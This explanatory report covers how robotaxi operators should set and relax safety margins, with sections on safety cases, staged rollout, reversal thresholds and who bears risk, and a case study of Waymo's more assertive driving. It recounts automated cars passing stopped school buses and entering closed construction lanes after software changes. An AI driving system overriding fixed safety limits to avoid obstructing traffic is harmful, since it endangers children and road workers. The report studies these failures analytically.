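| Situation | Fixed limit | Adjustable tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a main road | The gap covers even a sluggish start | Any extra seconds |
| Person near the kerb | Never drive at someone in the path | How early to slow for someone who might step out |
| Dark traffic signal | Stop, then give way to cross traffic | How long to wait for a remote assistant |
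| Road works | Stay out of closed lanes | How early to change lanes |
| Emergency scene | Follow the crew's instructions and keep their route clear | How far away to choose another route |

The first row shows how to relax a margin without losing a guarantee. The car needs 5 seconds on a sluggish start, so cutting the required gap from 8 seconds to 5 preserves any proof that it clears the junction in time. Cutting it to 4 invalidates the proof for sluggish starts, even if the crash record is good. To use a 4-second gap, an engineer must first make the car start more reliably, show that it does, and redo the proof. The same applies to the braking limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. With a conformal margin, the engineer must also measure prediction errors again, because people will respond differently to the car when its margin changes.

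Changing the software that detects when a limit applies can also weaken the limit. Suppose a car treats a shape as a person if the probability that it is one exceeds 10%. Raising that threshold to 30% would prevent some needless stops, but the car would also drive at more people, even though the rule against doing so had not changed. Thresholds that determine when a fixed limit applies should therefore be as hard to relax as the limit itself.

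### Safety cases and staged release

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The UN rules require companies to produce one. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after release (UN News, 2026).

Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, has published the framework of its safety case. The top-level claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. This is supported by narrower claims, each with its own evidence, for example that the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works and stays safe when something fails. Waymo argues in its published approach for the absence of unreasonable risk, partly by comparing its software with a model of a human driver who is never tired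 or distracted. In June 2026 the company announced a virtual driver called ReD, which it likened to a crash-test dummy for behaviour (Dent, 2026, *Waymo Made A Virtual Human Driver To Improve Its Robotaxis*).

An attentive model driver is a demanding benchmark for avoiding a crash once a conflict has begun. It is less useful for judging whether the car created the conflict by stopping, because then the driver behind is the one who has to react. A safety case for a shorter gap would need to show separately that the change lowers total risk, with evidence about traffic both behind and in front of the car.

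Engineers can gather that evidence in stages, starting with simulations in which other drivers respond to the car, then moving to a test track and to a few cars with safety drivers. Next, part of the fleet can use the 5-second gap while the rest keeps the 8-second one on the same streets. Public crash records lack this comparison between the same robotaxi with a larger and a smaller margin. Choosing the cars at random prevents the company from trying the new setting only on easy routes.

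At every stage, the company has to measure obstruction as well as crashes. Useful measures include minutes spent stopped in a live lane, the number of vehicles held up, and delays to buses and emergency crews. Minutes are better than a count of stops, in which a two-minute pause and a 40-minute blockage would each count as one. The company's crash count should include collisions between other vehicles near its car, which the car's cameras may record even if nothing touches it.

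### When to reverse a change

Before releasing a change, the company should write down which results would make it reverse the change. After the release, a team that likes the new setting can usually find a reason not to count a crash, such as low sun or a speeding driver.

Suppose that the company expects 1.9 crashes per million merges with its new gap but fears that the true figure is 4.2. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each merge 20 times a day makes four million merges in 200 days. In that time, it should have about 8 crashes at the expected rate and about 17 at the feared rate. If the company decides to return to the old gap at the 13th crash, it has about a 5% chance of reversing a good change and about an 85% chance of reversing a bad one, but by then most of the extra crashes from a bad change would already have happened.

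More frequent events give a faster warning. If main-road drivers have to brake hard in 2 of every 1,000 merges when the gap is adequate and in 4 when it is too short, the fleet will record about 40 such events a day in the first case and about 80 in the second. A limit of 60 separates the two on almost any day. Over 200 days, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so the rule might require two days in a row above the limit. The company also has to check that hard braking is correlated with crashes, because a distracted driver who never brakes would not appear in the count.

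If a car with the new setting drives into a closed lane or toward a person, the company should return to the old setting at once, without waiting for statistics, and find out why it happened. It should also switch back if obstruction does not fall, because the shorter gap then adds risk without any benefit. Switching back has a drawback, since it restores the long waits and the danger behind the car. The company should rehearse the switch before it needs to make it.

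### Gradual loosening

Small changes can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved. Suppose a company's tests cannot detect an increase in risk of less than 10%, so each software release may be up to 10% riskier than the one before. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times the original. To prevent this, the company should compare every release with both its predecessor and a fixed baseline, such as the last version that outsiders reviewed.

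The UN rules prevent one way that safety margins could gradually shrink. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated driving system cannot rely on learning that modifies the system in real time, so a car cannot teach itself over a few weeks that smaller gaps usually work. Its engineers can still make the gaps smaller through a series of updates. Separate guidance from SAE would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This is sensible for a single problem, but ten small problems could each pass even if their combined risk is unreasonable.

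An update can also loosen a limit by accident. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might explain why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo would not address this directly when Zipper asked. Running the same tests of every limit before each release would catch at least the failures engineers have already thought of.

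### Who bears the risk

A change that lowers total risk can raise it for some people. Cutting the required gap from 8 to 5 seconds lowers the total in the example from 5.2 to 1.9. But suppose that a quarter of the crashes while merging involve cyclists on the main road, and none of the crashes from waiting do. The cyclists' risk then rises fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25 per million merges, while the risk to drivers behind the car falls.

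*Automated vehicles*, which sets out the UK's draft principles, proposes that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate", so a company could argue that a fivefold increase in a very small risk is acceptable. A cap on the risk to each group would be clearer, and companies can report the data needed to check it. Waymo already publishes separate injury figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

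In the example, the car can avoid most of the trade-off between risk and waiting by keeping the 8-second gap when it sees a cyclist coming and using 5 seconds otherwise. If cyclists are uncommon on that road, the average wait hardly changes. On a busy cycling route the car would wait much longer, and the company should probably send it by a different route.

### Harms too rare to measure

No staged release will measure the rarest harms, such as deaths, which matter most. If human drivers have one death per 80 million miles, a company needs about 240 million miles without any deaths to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse. A 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, which Zipper cites, concluded that demonstrating safety could take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, accepts that the company doesn't yet have the mileage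 to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. A company that restarts its count after each major update, as Koopman recommends, may never accumulate enough miles.

The UK government cites this problem as a reason not to set a numerical target. Early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a company has met one, and collision figures become available only after the government has had to decide. Its draft relies instead on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. Members of the public in government workshops also found it easier to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour than statistics.

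Examiners can test behaviour before anyone gets hurt, but one car's good behaviour does not guarantee a safe fleet. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. This overlooks failures that many identical cars share. One careful driver can pause at a dark traffic signal to make sure it is safe to go without doing any harm, but hundreds of robotaxis pausing for the same reason can block a city. Tests need to cover the whole fleet, including its remote staff, under that kind of load.

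How quickly a company would learn of a mistake should also determine which safety margins it may adjust. It can adjust the gap in traffic that a car accepts at a junction, because a bad setting will lead to hard braking and near misses within days. It cannot do the same with the margin for passing a stopped school bus, because children seldom run out and the first clear evidence of a mistake might be an injured child. The company should leave that kind of margin unchanged until it has evidence that it can gather without waiting for someone to be hurt.

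## What happened when a robotaxi operator made its cars more assertive

By late 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed that Waymo's robotaxis were driving less cautiously, and the company confirmed that the change was intentional. The fleet's record since then is a rare public test of less cautious driving, but it is a poor experiment because Waymo has published no comparison with cars that kept the old style and has updated the software many times. The fleet also grew (one recall covered 3,067 cars, and another a year later covered 4,488), so incidents would probably have become more common even if each car had driven as before.

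### Assertive and aggressive driving

An assertive driver takes their turn, or a fair gap, promptly and in a way that others can understand. At a four-way stop, for example, an assertive driver who arrives first sets off at once. An aggressive driver forces others to react to avoid harm, for example by arriving second and setting off anyway, so that the first driver has to brake.

The same manoeuvre can be assertive or aggressive. Suppose a delivery truck blocks a car's lane on a two-way street, and the car has to travel about 25 m, partly on the wrong side of the road, to get past. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², the car takes five seconds, in which an oncoming car at 13 m/s covers 65 m. If the oncoming car is 150 m away at the start, the two are still 60 m apart when the first car is back in its lane, and passing is assertive. If it is 70 m away, its driver has to brake, and passing is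 aggressive.

Neither label depends on the law. A U-turn at a no-U-turn sign on an empty street is illegal but forces nobody to react.

### What Waymo said and what people saw

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He gave the example of a stopped delivery truck. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

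In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car arrived at a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other car go every time. Now, if the Waymo gets there first, it is more likely to take its turn.

Some passengers benefited. Jennifer Jeffries used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown, and once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Jeffries now finds the cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass other cars uncomfortably closely. Other road users were less pleased. A car began accelerating as soon as Marc Schreiber had passed in front of it on a crosswalk. Sophia Yen followed two Waymo cars that changed lanes together in a tunnel where Yen had never seen anyone change lanes. Bindley also describes a car that changed lanes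 without signalling, and another that made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers in San Bruno.

Few of these accounts clearly describe aggressive driving. The car at the crosswalk startled Schreiber but did not force anyone to move. The lane change without a signal was not properly assertive, because it gave other drivers no warning. The U-turn broke a rule but affected nobody, as far as the account shows. A handful of anecdotes also cannot show how often such incidents happen.

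Ludwick would not discuss particular violations but said that the software "is designed to respect the rules of the road". The cars can still break those rules. Ludwick added that road rules can conflict, in which case Waymo's engineers have to decide which one takes priority.

The San Bruno officers could not ticket a car without a driver. California has since changed its rules so that police can cite one, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Emergency officials can also tell a company to get its fleet out of an area within two minutes.

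### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped to let students off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

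Waymo filed a recall on 10 December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. These features already existed, but the fault appeared only when a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. Missy Cummings was therefore right to suspect a flawed update, at least for these incidents.

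The cars in these incidents recognised the bus and stopped or began to stop for it. Then a mistaken prediction triggered the rule against obstruction, a tolerance, which overrode the rule to stay stopped. The rule to stay stopped should have been a fixed limit, and Waymo's remedy restored its priority.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses, and of no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). They asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed its recent updates were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

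Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A remote assistant wrongly told an empty Waymo car that a stopped bus's signals were not active, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it.

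Eleven days later, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA (2026). It was drop-off time and other children were nearby, so a more cautious driver might have slowed down beforehand. But the incident alone does not show that the car's new driving style caused the collision.

In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the school-bus update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it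 has had no citations since March.

The update did not end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the review, so more incidents after the update could still mean a lower rate.

### Closed freeway lanes

The first freeway incidents that Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

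On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) that week described a similar ride, in which the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" with police behind it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. Its update helped cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

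The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the following week, which would match the three incidents on 9 November.

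Another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past a traffic break before police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the California Highway Patrol creates a traffic break by weaving a patrol car slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. This holds traffic back so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the decision. KQED reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

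Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

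The second recall concerns intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car. The car had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

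### Was assertiveness the cause?

A simple model shows why outsiders can't easily tell. Suppose that a car moves into a lane when

p × C < D

where p is the probability it assigns to the lane being closed, C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and D is the penalty for staying where it is. The numbers below are invented, and the lane really is closed in every row.

| Car | p | C | D | p × C | Result |
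|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works properly | 90% | 100 | 5 | 90 | Stays out |
| Misses most of the cones | 2% | 100 | 5 | 2 | Enters |
| Gives closures too little weight | 90% | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Enters |
| Unsure, with a low penalty for waiting | 15% | 100 | 5 | 15 | Stays out |
| Unsure, with a high penalty for waiting | 15% | 100 | 20 | 15 | Enters |

The three cars that enter look the same to a road worker. The last one enters because an engineer made it more assertive by raising D, but the higher D changes its decision only because the car is unsure about the closure. A car that is 90% sure of the closure stays out at either value of D.

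D can also be high for reasons unrelated to assertiveness. Waymo said that in the May incidents its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the first explanation is right, a car may have entered a closed lane because its software was too cautious about another hazard.

| Incidents | Reported circumstances | Could assertiveness have contributed? |
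|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car moved so as not to obstruct the bus | Yes |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Probably not |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise closure signs | Probably not |
| Bay Area construction, May 2026 | Wrong priorities, an unrecognised zone, or both | Possibly |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | The cars entered and kept driving | Possibly |
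| Traffic break, November 2026 | The car tried to pass the police | Possibly |
| Officer directing traffic | Something hid the officer | Probably not |

The school-bus fault has the strongest connection to the more assertive driving. The car drove on to avoid obstructing others, which is also Waymo's reason for making its cars more assertive. The faulty release also reached most of the fleet in the same month as the tunnel and U-turn incidents. But the recall report doesn't mention a change in driving style, and the features that avoid obstruction existed before the fault.

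The traffic break probably involved two failures. The car seems not to have recognised that nobody was allowed to pass, and its driving policy let it use the shoulder to get around a slow vehicle. A more cautious car with the same recognition fault would have stayed behind the patrol car, and nobody would have noticed the fault. An operator that makes its cars more assertive may therefore discover faults that caution had hidden.

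Waymo could test for a connection by replaying the recorded incidents with the old, more passive settings to see whether the cars would still have entered the lanes. Neither the school-bus recall report nor the June freeway recall report includes such a test, so the public evidence does not establish the cause.

The change did not visibly worsen Waymo's overall crash record, which remained much better than that of human drivers. Most of the miles in the company's June 2026 figures were driven after July 2025. But those figures don't count incidents in which a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, however much it endangers the workers.

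### Stopping too much and too little

Waymo's cars held up traffic in San Francisco by waiting at dark traffic signals, but the same fleet also failed to stay stopped for school buses. With floodwater, too, its cars have both stopped when they should have kept moving and kept moving when they should have stopped. In a May 2026 recall, Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In the November storm, a car on Oak Street stopped and blocked what was reportedly the shallowest lane.

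Adjusting a single caution threshold can't correct both needless stops and failures to stop. Suppose a car scores each hazard from 0 to 1 and stops if the score is above a threshold. It gives 0.6 to shallow water it could safely cross and 0.3 to a closed lane it has only partly recognised. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops at the water and enters the closed lane. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 keeps it out of the closed lane, but it still stops at the water and at many other harmless things. Raising the threshold to 0.7 gets it through the water but still lets it into the closed lane. It gets both right only if engineers improve the scores so that the closed lane ranks above the water, or write a separate rule for each.

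Cars need a separate rule of this kind for the officer at the intersection. A car that loses sight of the officer should stay stopped, because the last instruction may still apply. But if the officer has left, a car that waits for another signal will block the intersection. The car has to remember the instruction, look for signs that ordinary traffic has resumed, and ask for help if it cannot tell.

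Keeping the cars off freeways immediately protects the road workers there, but it makes trips slower. It does not make the software better at recognising a closed lane, and city streets have road works too.
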